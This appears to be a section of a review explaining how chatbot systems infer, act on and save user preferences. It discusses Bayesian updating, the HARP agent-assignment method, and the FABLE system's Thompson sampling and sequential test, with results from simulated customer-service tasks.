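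### Updating a guess as evidence arrives

A system can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of being a novice and asks what a basic term means, which novices do four times as often as experts. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or a 63% chance. If the user then makes a remark that is four times as likely to come from an expert, the chance returns to 30%. A system that had recorded the user as a novice after the first message might never make that correction.

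*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests HARP, a method for assigning tasks to AI agents with hidden preferences. HARP keeps a probability for each type an agent might be and updates these probabilities after every round. Several competing methods instead keep a description of each agent in the language model's prompt.

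They also found that learning can stall when the same assignment is best for nearly every type, because the agents' reactions then reveal nothing about their types. A chatbot likewise learns nothing about a user's type from giving a response that suits everybody. One version of HARP therefore gives extra weight to assignments that help to distinguish the types, much as a chatbot might ask a question to learn more about a user. In a game about contributing to a common fund, this version had the lowest regret of any method that wasn't given the true types, and this held for each of the four language models tested. It didn't improve scores in open-ended dialogue, which is closer to what chatbots do.

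### FABLE: using a preference before saving it

Jin and colleagues' system, FABLE, needs much stronger evidence to save a preference permanently than to act on it. FABLE is a small program outside the language model. For each request it decides how the model should use its memory, whether the model should look something up or ask a question, and what style of answer to give. It rules out anything forbidden, such as using memory without permission, and scores the remaining combinations:

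$$\text{expected feedback}=\text{default score}-\text{cost}+\text{this user's preference}.$$

The developer fixes the default score and the cost in advance, so FABLE only has to learn how the user differs from the default. It bases its first estimate on what the user says at the start, and later feedback can overturn that estimate. Feedback on one combination also informs the estimates for others that share a component. For example, if a user dislikes a clarifying question, FABLE becomes less likely to ask one, whatever the memory setting.

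FABLE chooses actions by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a set of preferences at random from those still plausible, with likelier sets drawn more often, and picks the action that would be best if that set were correct. It therefore acts on uncertain preferences from the first request, whereas the pessimistic method described earlier avoids responses with little supporting evidence.

Saving a preference is riskier, because the saved record can affect how the system interprets later requests. FABLE does so only if the preference passes a *sequential test*, which allows for repeated checking. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check. If a system checks such an interval after each of 20 ratings from a user who has no preference, it has about a 25% chance of wrongly finding one at least once.

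FABLE uses a wider interval. With a single preference to learn, the interval extends $\beta$ standard deviations on either side of the current estimate, where

$$\beta=R+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{s_0}{\alpha s}}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the initial estimate, $s$ is the standard deviation of the current estimate, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of ever saving a preference in the wrong direction. $R$ is an assumed limit on how far the true preference can be from the initial estimate, in units of $s_0$. FABLE saves the preference once the whole interval is on one side of zero and the user has given a minimum number of relevant ratings.

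The extra caution requires more data. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and both $R$ and $s_0$ to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the noise in each rating. With these settings and typical ratings, FABLE would need about 18 ratings to save a preference worth 0.5 points on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with five using an ordinary 95% interval. The guarantee assumes that the preference doesn't change and that $R$ is large enough. It also covers only the direction of the preference, so FABLE could save one that is real but too small to matter.

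The main test used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. One artificial user profile preferred concise answers and the other preferred explanations that weren't too long. FABLE learned from 20 tasks in each setting. The researchers then used 20 new tasks to measure how well the length of its answers matched the profile.

| Method | Match to preferred length (0–1) | Tasks completed |
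|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| FABLE without initial preferences | 0.553 | 58.3% |
| FABLE without learning from feedback | 0.693 | 62.5% |
| FABLE without saving preferences | 0.686 | 60.0% |
| Full FABLE | 0.717 | 62.5% |

FABLE clearly adapted the length of its answers, but it achieved over 90% of the improvement by using the initial preferences, without learning from feedback. Learning and saving together added 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.045). This test favours asking users for their preferences at the start, because the profiles FABLE received were correct.

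The difference in completed tasks between full FABLE and the language model alone could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 7.9 percentage points). Jin and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of more than 2 points would matter, and the results don't rule out a loss that large. Completion fell from 85% to 73% for the airline and rose from 48% to 62% for the telephone company.

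The evidence on saving preferences is mixed. In the customer service test, the match to preferred length was 0.031 lower when FABLE couldn't save preferences. In a separate test on mathematics problems with one artificial user, the match to the user's preferences was 0.711 when FABLE could save them and 0.758 when it couldn't. The match was highest, at 0.795, when the language model had the user's full profile in its prompt, but unlike FABLE, that model didn't also have to avoid costly styles of explanation. All these comparisons use average scores, so we can't tell from them how often the sequential test stopped FABLE from saving a wrong preference.
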